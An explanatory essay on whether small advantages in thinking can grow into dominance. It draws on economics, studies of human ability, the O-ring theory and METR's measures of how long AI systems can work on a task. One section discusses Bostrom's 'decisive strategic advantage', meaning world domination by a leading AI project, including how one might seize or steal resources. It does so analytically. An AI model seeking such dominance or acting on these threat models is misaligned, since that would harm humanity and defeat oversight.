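# Increasing returns and winner-take-all dynamics: can a small advantage in thinking grow into dominance?

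## How could a small advantage in thinking grow into dominance?

A cognitive edge is an advantage in the quality or speed of thinking, held by a person, a firm, an army, a state or a set of AI systems. Its value depends heavily on the setting. A tailor who works out patterns 5% faster than a neighbouring tailor will sell perhaps 5% more coats. When two drug companies race for the same patent, the one that finds the answer a week earlier gets the patent and the other gets nothing, although their laboratories may be almost equally good. An investor with slightly better judgement can reinvest the profits, so that a difference too small to notice in the first year becomes large over a career.

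Economists, sociologists and military theorists studied how small advantages grow into dominance long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The subject matters more now because several companies are trying to build systems that think better or faster than people. Observers disagree about how much power such systems would bring. Some expect further gains in thinking to add little power after a point, while others expect even a narrow lead to widen until nobody can catch up.

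### Why extra intelligence might soon stop paying

An input has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less than the one before, as with the fifth sack of fertiliser on the same field. The argument that this applies to thinking is that getting anything done also takes data, experiments, materials, money and other people's consent. Better thinking alone does not increase the supply of these, so at some point they limit progress and still better thinking adds little. Some outcomes also depend on chance, which thinking cannot remove. It seems to follow that someone slightly cleverer than their rivals ends up only slightly more powerful, and that even a very large edge adds less power than its size suggests.

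The best-known version of the argument about shortages is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei borrows an example from economics, an air force that gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes, and asks the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and on what timescale? The essay names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells in a dish won't grow faster for a cleverer biologist. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to untangle. Human laws and habits get in the way. Physical laws also set limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

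Returns to intelligence can diminish and still be high. Amodei's essay rejects the strong form of the argument, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and predicts that AI could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. One reason is that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky search. Another is that many of the discoveries came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei also expects intelligence to reduce some of the limits on it over time, for example by inventing experiments that don't need live animals.

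The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the part of the argument about chance most fully in their November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that skill at processing information gives less of an advantage as the planning horizon lengthens. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated forecaster easily beats a crude one, but everybody's errors grow with the horizon until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to ignore questions that simple rules can answer and questions nobody can answer, and to work in the "Goldilocks zone" between them. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

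Chaos limits how much a cleverer forecaster can gain. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies any error about its position by five, an initial error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces. A forecaster who measures the starting position a thousand times more precisely can follow the ball for about four more bounces. One whose measurement is 5% better gains about a thirtieth of a bounce.

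A commenter on the essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that skilled players keep the ball in scoring positions by repeatedly correcting its path, which doesn't require a long forecast. A general or a chief executive can likewise revise a plan every week. Barak and Edelman have shown at most that grand schemes fixed in advance are a poor use of intelligence. Chaos does much less to reduce the advantage of noticing and correcting errors sooner.

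Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which male doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and male mayors about 0.6. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. In the same data, however, the executives' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest, while their pay nearly triples. These averages don't show how much of the difference in pay is due to ability, but they are compatible with a modest advantage in ability bringing a large reward.

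Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters rather than intelligence, and that humans gained power through tools and knowledge while their brains hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interest, because both tasks involve some unavoidable error and such humans are already close to the minimum.

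Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasize delays. Factories took nearly 40 years to turn electric dynamos into higher productivity, because owners had to redesign the whole building around them. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took two decades because a car's mistakes on real roads can kill. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that an AI system cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the system.

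Critics dispute nearly all of this. The writer Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant the limit for people equipped with data, training and tools, and that this limit moves. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits.

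Even if the sceptics are right on each of these points, their argument has a gap. It covers the step from thinking to performance, which is how much better a forecast, a drug or a business plan becomes when the mind behind it improves. A further step leads from performance to power. If a slightly better drug takes the whole market, it hardly matters that the slight improvement took a great deal of extra intelligence. Diminishing returns in performance and increasing returns in power can therefore hold at the same time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) relies on this second step when it argues that no AI developer can risk holding back. It reasons that whoever reaches advanced capabilities first may capture the entire market through network effects (a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it), better data and concentrated talent.

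### Convex payoffs, repetition and feedback

People who say that small advantages "snowball" often run together three processes that behave quite differently.

One mechanism is a convex payoff, in which equal increases in ability bring ever larger increases in reward. If reward rises with the cube of ability, a person who is 5% better earns about 16% more, and the next five percentage points of ability add about 17 more. The extreme case is a winner-take-all contest, in which reward depends on rank and a narrow win brings most or all of the prize. A convex payoff gives a large reward for a small difference in ability but doesn't widen that difference. If the winner doesn't use the prize to improve, the next contest starts from the same 5% advantage.

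Repetition makes a small advantage more likely to decide who finishes ahead, because luck tends to average out. If one of two players has a 52.5% chance of winning each round, that player has about a 69% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds and about a 94% chance over 1,001 rounds. The better player still wins, on average, only five more rounds than the other in every hundred, but is more certain to finish ahead. That certainty matters little when rewards are proportional to rounds won, and a great deal when the overall winner takes everything. The calculation assumes that luck affects each round independently. The effects of a war or a financial crash that hits every round at once do not average out.

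Feedback is the only one of the three in which the gap feeds its own growth. Better judgement earns profits that pay for more analysts; a better AI system helps its developer build the next one. Against this works diffusion, the spread of a technology or method from its leader to others, as rivals copy products, hire staff away and read published research. The simplest way to set the two against each other is one equation:

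rate of change of the gap = (feedback − diffusion) × gap

Here the gap is the percentage by which the leader is ahead, feedback is the yearly rate at which that lead increases itself, and diffusion is the yearly rate at which rivals close it. If feedback is 15% a year and diffusion is 5%, the gap grows by about 10% a year. If the rates are reversed, it shrinks by about 10% a year. Whether the gap grows or shrinks does not depend on its initial size, which only affects the timing. At 10% growth a year, a leader who starts 10% ahead reaches any larger lead about seven years before one who starts 5% ahead.

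In the equation, diminishing returns can lower the feedback rate. Amodei, for example, thinks AI systems will probably help create better AI systems, but with a smaller effect than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will come to limit what the smarter system can do. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe have a more ambiguous effect. If organisations take decades to absorb a new method, the leader is slow to turn it into power, but the followers are also slow to catch up.

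Actual growth rates change over time because a follower far behind has more to copy, and a leader may run out of profitable places to reinvest. Models of two competing economies allow for this. In some markets, an early lead also becomes locked in, and later choices no longer overturn it.

### One 5% edge under four rules

Suppose two firms are identical except that one is 5% better, and luck plays no part. The table shows the better firm's reward relative to its rival's. In the last two rows, reward is proportional to ability, and only the gap in ability changes.

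| Rule | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in proportion to ability | 5% more | 5% more | 5% more |
| Reward by rank, all to the winner | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Gap grows 10% a year | 5% more | 13% more | 87% more |
| Gap shrinks 10% a year | 5% more | 1.7% more | 0.2% more |

Under reward by rank, the leader dominates from the first day, but a rival can take the whole prize by improving just over 5%. If the 5% gap instead grows by 10% a year, it stays small for a decade, and the leader takes about 31 years to become twice as good as the follower. The rules can also combine. Under reward by rank, a leader whose gap is shrinking still collects the entire prize every year until luck outweighs what remains of the gap. If the leader spends each prize on getting better, the convex payoff feeds back into ability, and a gap that would have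 closed may start to widen.

### Decisive strategic advantage, and who might hold it

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. This takes a much larger lead than dominating a market or even being the strongest state. As Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, whether the first project to build a superhuman AI gets such an advantage depends on its lead over the next project. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of some months would mean little if AI took decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but if that took weeks, the runner-up might still be near the start when the leader finished.

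In the same guide, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group working alone falls behind the rest of the world even if it starts with better tools. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Under the gap equation, a 5% edge would take about 128 years to reach that level if it grew 10% a year, and less than 18 years if it doubled every year. One reader objected that the figure is too high, since a project might seize or steal what it needs without outproducing the world. Christiano replied that others would more likely confiscate the assets of a firm that had grown so rich. A small edge can therefore grow into dominance only if feedback is very fast or the advantage goes a very long time without spreading, and if rivals do not act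 together in the meantime.

It also matters who holds the advantage. A brilliant individual may gain almost nothing from it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together, and much less from cunning.

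AI complicates this because one system can act as a large number of workers. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei treats this level of ability as the point where the risks concern civilisation as a whole. Even a million copies of an AI no better than a competent professional, running at ten times human speed, would do ten million years of human work in one year, at least on tasks that do not have to wait for an experiment. Their advantage would come from numbers, speed and coordination. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans.

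Millions of AI copies do not amount to one contender because, as Grace points out, different parties across society may control them. AI could then outproduce humanity without anyone holding a decisive advantage, since each party's opponents would have AI too. Barak and Edelman propose comparing a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they expect the all-AI company to have only a slight lead. Patel expects fully automated firms to beat the rest through ordinary competition, without any single AI outthinking everyone.

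## Does output rise more than in proportion to a person's ability?

Armies and schools have tested the abilities of millions of people, and researchers can compare the scores with what those people achieved decades later. Greater ability is associated with greater achievement even at the top of the human range. It is much harder to establish whether achievement rises at an increasing rate with ability, partly because test scores have no natural unit.

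### Patents and incomes within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, gave the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children under 13. Very able students nearly all score close to the maximum at the usual age, but at 12 their scores still vary. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports outcomes over 25 years later for more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability for their age. Of the quarter with the highest scores, 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the lowest quarter and about 1% of the general population. Incomes in the top 5% went to 10.5% of the highest quarter and 4.8% of the lowest. The lowest quarter were thus no more likely than other Americans to have a very high income, although they were only in their mid-thirties.

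Higher scorers also earn more degrees, which could explain the difference in patents. Park, Lubinski and Benbow therefore grouped 1,586 participants by the level of their highest degree (*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, 2008). Among participants with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the maths score from age 13.

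These results count against the "threshold hypothesis", the idea that extra ability stops mattering beyond some point, often set at an IQ of 120. In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed the research on creativity and found little consistent support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one had small samples, and the thresholds they reported differed.

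Output could rise with ability at a steady rate, so the absence of a threshold doesn't show that the curve gets steeper. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. About 15% of the first group and 9% of the second held patents, roughly the same as SMPY's top quarter. If the curve kept getting steeper, these groups should have done much better. The comparison is rough, though, because many of them qualified on verbal ability, which leads to books more often than to patents.

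In broader samples, the relationship between ability and outcomes looks close to a straight line. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, analysed 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies. They looked for a point where more ability stopped helping or began to hurt in education, work, health and social life. Most relationships were either roughly linear or practically nil, and nearly all the bends were too small to matter. Ability accounted for between 0.2% and 26% of the variation between people, depending on the outcome.

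### How much of this is cause?

A patent at 35 can't have caused a test score at 12, but educated parents or a good school could have caused both. Selection can also add to the original difference, because a child who scores well may get harder courses and a place at a university with better equipment and colleagues. Wai and Brown suggest that high ability may matter partly because a scientist first has to get into a good graduate programme.

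The tests also measure more than thinking. Borghans and colleagues (2016) found that grades and achievement tests generally predict life outcomes better than purer measures of intelligence do, because they also capture aspects of personality. Persistence may therefore account for some of the apparent return to ability.

Output also depends on much besides ability. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) reports that among 2,409 SMPY participants, 10.6% of the men and 1.3% of the women held a patent, an eightfold difference. The men's combined scores were only 0.4 standard deviations higher, although their strengths also leaned more towards mathematics. Interests, choice of field and opportunity presumably account for much of the rest of the gap.

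Wai and Brown put the correlation between ability and creative achievement in the general population at about 0.16, or 0.21 after correction for unreliable measurement. At 0.21, people one standard deviation above the mean in ability would average about a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean in achievement. The research behind these figures relies heavily on a single questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and it excludes gifted samples.

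### Does performance follow a power law?

Another argument is that if ability follows a bell curve but a few people produce a large share of all results, output seems to rise more than in proportion to ability.

In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), the management scholars Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 94% of the samples, a power law fitted individual performance better than a bell curve did. Under a power law, each doubling of output reduces the number of people who reach it by the same factor. For example, if a quarter of the researchers who write at least 10 papers write at least 20, then a quarter of those who write at least 20 write at least 40. Under a bell curve, the number falls much faster at high levels of output, so almost no one would be that productive.

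James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that much of the skew came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. For researchers, the measure was the number of articles published in the five leading journals of each field. This records a rare success, ignores the rest of the job and omits everyone who tried to publish in those journals and failed. Beck and his co-authors argued that a fair test needs measures that cover many kinds of behaviour, include everyone in the job and give all of them a similar opportunity to perform. With measures closer to that standard, performance looked much more like a bell curve.

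Chance alone can make output very unequal. If all the researchers in a field were equally good and each published, purely by chance, an average of one leading article per decade, about 37% would publish none in a given decade, and the luckiest 8% would write 26% of the articles. Unequal output on its own is therefore weak evidence of unequal ability. The same caution applies to Amodei's observation that a few scientists make most of the major discoveries. Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single success, but an early discovery also brings funding and good students, which make the next one easier.

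Still, for some purposes it makes sense to count only rare successes. A drug company that wants a patent, for example, gains nothing from a researcher's good conduct in meetings. O'Boyle and Aguinis probably describe the distribution of prizes better, and Beck, Beatty and Sackett the distribution of everyday work. Neither result shows how output varies with ability, because that requires an ability score for each person. SMPY has both ability scores and records of output. Its participants earned 817 patents, and Park's percentages imply that fewer than 200 people held them all, an average of more than four each, in a group where everyone was in the top 1% of ability.

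### Pay among Nordic conscripts

Pay is a poor measure of output because it also depends on bargaining, the size of the market and what employers can observe. Böhm and colleagues, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in finance rose sharply over several decades, although the ability of Swedish finance workers did not improve, even at the top. They concluded that these workers were capturing a growing share of their industry's profits. In some markets, a tiny difference in quality can also multiply pay many times over, so the gap in pay is weak evidence of how much more the better person produces.

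The best data are on pay. Sweden and its neighbours tested nearly every young man for military service and can link the scores to tax records. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages around the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern, on the theory that family background and early luck matter most for the highest positions.

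This plateau shows how able the top earners are, but not how much the most able people earn. If 5% of 1,000 very able people and 1% of 9,000 moderately able people reach a top income, high ability makes success five times as likely. Yet 90 of the 140 top earners are only moderately able, because that group is nine times as large.

The plateau may also exist only in the Swedish data. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö looked for it among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They report, in a summary quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), that ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Men in the top percentile of earnings scored on average one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom percentile.

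*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft that uses only the Finnish data, reports that men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile of ability. Those at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged about the 68th, and those in the top 1% averaged the 80th. When men were grouped by ability instead, earnings also rose with ability throughout, a little more steeply near the top.

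The coarse Swedish test scale does not seem to explain the disagreement. It has nine grades, and about 15% of the men are in the top two according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog, so it hardly separates the able from the exceptional. But Finland also uses nine grades, and the curve barely changed when Terviö replaced them with finer scores. Terviö considers two other explanations. The countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently, or future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Terviö still calls the difference a mystery.

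The two sides disagree only about the top tenth of earners. Both find that the best-paid 1% are clearly above average in ability but that most are far from the extreme. The same was true of the Swedish chief executives whom Barak and Edelman cite. Personality also affects pay. The Finnish army also tested its conscripts on traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, and Terviö found a curve of nearly the same shape for those scores.

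### Why the shape depends on the scale

We can say that output rises "more than in proportion" to ability only if we measure ability on a scale with a true zero and equal units, as we do height. IQ has neither. Test-makers rank people by the number of questions they answer correctly, then assign scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they think 30% better than the average person.

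The table shows four imaginary people. Their output is the same whichever way one measures their ability.

| Percentile | IQ | Problems solved per hour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 84th | 115 | 20 | 2 |
| 98th | 130 | 40 | 4 |
| 99.9th | 145 | 80 | 8 |

The curve of output against ability is convex when ability is measured in IQ points. It is far more convex in percentiles, where the first 34 points add one unit of output and the last two add four. If ability is measured in problems solved per hour, output is exactly proportional to it. Stretching or squeezing the ability scale can straighten a convex curve or make a straight line convex, so the convexity in IQ partly reflects how test-makers assign the numbers.

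Park writes that the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, because it runs from an IQ of about 137 to beyond 200. In percentiles, the same group covers one hundredth of the range. On the bell curve that puts the start of the top 1% at 137, about one person in five billion would reach 200, so nobody can have checked that an IQ point at that level represents the same difference in ability as one near the middle.

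The scale used to measure results matters just as much. In Terviö's data, a man's earnings rank rises in an almost straight line with his ability rank between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability. When Terviö plots earnings in euros, the curve steepens more at the top, because the euro gap between neighbouring ranks is widest among high earners.

Comparisons between groups don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. The top quarter of SMPY participants were 2.75 times as likely as the bottom quarter to hold a patent, and this is true on any scale that ranks them in the same order. The scale also doesn't matter in a contest decided by rank. In a process that reinvests its gains, the important quantity is the extra output an edge yields, which one can measure directly in money or finished work without using test scores.

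### Do nations gain more from ability than individuals?

The economist Garett Jones argues that studies of individuals miss most of the value of ability. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages. Jones and Joel Schneider found that one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with about 6% higher income per person. A ten-point difference therefore goes with about 10% higher wages within a country, but nearly 80% higher income per person between countries.

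Jones attributes the gap to spillovers, which are benefits to people other than the one with the ability. In his account, groups with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and vote for better economic policies. They can also run delicate production processes in which one person's mistake ruins everyone's work. A clever worker receives only a small part of these benefits in wages.

Much of the evidence linking national IQ to economic growth uses estimates compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small, unrepresentative samples for many poor countries and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring ones. International school tests are better data and also predict growth, but they don't show whether higher scores cause it. Richer countries have healthier children and better schools, which raise scores, and stable government could raise both scores and incomes. In *Hive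 Mind*, Jones presents these findings as general tendencies and warns that almost every case is an exception.

Errors in individual test scores can't explain the gap, because good IQ tests are reliable enough that correcting for these errors would raise the 1% only slightly. Jones and Schneider found that immigrants to the United States earn about 1% more for each extra point in their home country's average score, so most of the 6% disappears when people from different countries work in the same place. Jones would expect this, because the immigrants now share the same neighbours. But they also share the same courts, roads and machines, so an economist who thinks institutions make countries rich would expect the same result. The sixfold difference is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much spillovers might contribute.

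### What carries over to AI systems

An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age, and AI systems have no such reference group, so developers use other scales. An improvement from 90% to 95% on a benchmark can be described as about 6% more right answers or as half as many mistakes. Ratings based on head-to-head contests, such as the Elo system in chess, have no true zero. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or champions, and doesn't measure how much more useful work the better one could do. The length of task a system can finish, or the cost of a finished piece of work, comes closer to measuring useful output.

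In the human studies, extra ability still helps within the top 1%, which is one reason to doubt that gains from AI must run out near the level of the best people. The studies contain no evidence about what happens beyond that level. They are also a weak guide to the size of any gain, because human test scores are mixed up with advantages such as family money and a place at a good university, which have no direct equivalent in software. Comparisons between AI systems are confounded too, because a newer system often comes with better tools and more computing power, which can raise its output even if its thinking is no better.

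If Jones is right about spillovers, they could matter more for AI developers than for clever individuals. Most of the benefit a clever worker creates goes to colleagues and fellow citizens. But when a company runs a million copies of one AI system, the copies are one another's colleagues, so the gains from better cooperation among them would go first to the company, at least until competition forced it to pass them on to customers.

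## Why do small differences in reliability matter so much in long tasks?

Intelligence has no natural unit, but reliability can be measured as the share of steps that someone completes without a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and a worker gets each one right with probability q, regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing the task is qⁿ. The table compares a worker who gets 98% of steps right with one who gets 99% right.

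| Steps in the task | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 160 |

A worker who gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, the worker has the same chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If an employer wants tasks to succeed nine times in ten, the lengths fall to about 5 and 10 steps, but the better worker can still take on tasks twice as long.

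The ratio in the last column grows without limit, but a larger ratio doesn't always bring a larger practical advantage. The difference between the two success rates is greatest at about 69 steps, where the better worker finishes half the time and the other a quarter. At 500 steps both nearly always fail, so the ratio of 160 matters only to someone who can try many times and recognise a success. In 1,000 attempts, the better worker is almost certain to succeed at least once, while the other has a 4% chance. The weaker worker could match the better one by making about 160 times as many attempts. A surgeon can't do that, but a company with enough computers may be able to.

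### Kremer's O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather caused one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, to malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that much ordinary production works the same way. A company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounts are excellent.

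In Kremer's model, a worker's skill q is the average share of a product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one item in twenty, or someone who always reduces the value by 5%. Output depends on all the workers' q values multiplied together. Firms cannot replace quality with quantity, such as by hiring two mediocre chefs instead of one good one.

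This explains why skilled workers end up working together. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have q values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If each firm hires one of each kind, their combined output is 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. If one firm hires the two better workers and the other hires the two weaker ones, it is 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. A careless worker does the most damage where everyone else is careful, so the firm with the best staff will pay the most to fill its last post with someone equally good. Kremer suggests this is one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

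Small differences in skill also produce large differences in pay. In the model, employers give careful workers more machines because they waste less of the machines' value, and this widens the pay gap further. Wages are proportional to q^(n/(1 − α)), where α is capital owners' share of income. With 50 tasks and no capital, workers at 99% would earn about eight times as much as workers at 95%. If a third of income goes to capital owners, they would earn 22 times as much. This is close to the gap Kremer wanted to explain between the United States and Bangladesh, where income per person then differed by a factor of about twenty.

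More reliable workers also take on more complicated work. Adding a task makes the product more valuable but creates another chance to ruin it, and this risk is smaller for reliable workers. Kremer uses this to explain why rich countries make aircraft and poor countries make textiles.

The theory fits ten such patterns in wages and trade, although Kremer concedes that each may have other causes. The evidence on mistakes is weaker. Kremer cites a finding that one cotton worker in early twentieth-century New England did as much work as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China using the same equipment, but the finding doesn't show that mistakes caused the difference.

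Nobody dominates in Kremer's basic model. Competition for good workers raises their wages until no firm makes a profit, and the difference in skill stays the same size. Feedback appears only when employers cannot observe skill exactly. Workers then cannot be sure of having colleagues as skilled as themselves, so training pays better if everybody else trains too. A small education subsidy can therefore lead to a large rise in skill across a country, which is one way the spillovers Garett Jones describes could arise.

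### How many steps a language model can execute

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, allow a more direct test, because researchers can lengthen a task without making its steps harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same multiplication. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can finish with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles that number, and raising it to 99.75% roughly doubles it again. A test of short questions would show progress slowing down even while the length of task the model could finish kept doubling.

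Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model received a word at each turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

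Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's earlier output, it made more mistakes later, and using a larger model did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions the leading models of mid-2025 could do in one go, with reasoning allowed and at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini on about 99.81%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would correspond to an 18-fold difference in the number of steps.

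Keeping a running total is an artificial task that an ordinary computer program would never get wrong. The result shows how steeply task length can rise with accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how long a model can work on a real project.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more realistic tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the AI system usually works several times faster.

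These horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By then METR had few tasks hard enough for the best models, so the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

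The simplest explanation of METR's results applies the qⁿ formula to minutes instead of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time fits the data reasonably well. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. A developer 3.6 months behind the leader would have a model with half the horizon. On a task that the leader's model finishes half the time, the follower's would succeed a quarter of the time.

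Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a later analysis of the same data convinced him that the rate falls as a task goes on (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Success therefore declines more slowly on long tasks than qⁿ predicts, and the follower in the example would succeed about 35% of the time instead of 25%. The failure rate falls even faster for people. On a task ten times as long as their own 50% horizon, AI systems would succeed about 6% of the time and people about 20%, according to the fitted curves.

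The choice of curve matters even more for work that has to succeed 99% of the time. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while Ord's preferred curve implies about two minutes. Another curve fits slightly better and gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer than Ord's preferred curve does. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

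Human working time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

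Work inside companies appears to be much harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the task lengths models can handle, based on METR's benchmark, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the tests that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

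### How far the multiplication holds

Going from 98% to 99% reliability adds only one percentage point but halves the errors, so whether the edge counts as small depends on the scale, as with test scores. The number of steps also depends partly on how the task is described. Kremer points out that a waiter's job can count as one step at 97% reliability or as three steps (order, service and bill) at about 99% each. Either way, halving the errors doubles the number of customers the waiter can serve in a row before a mistake becomes more likely than not.

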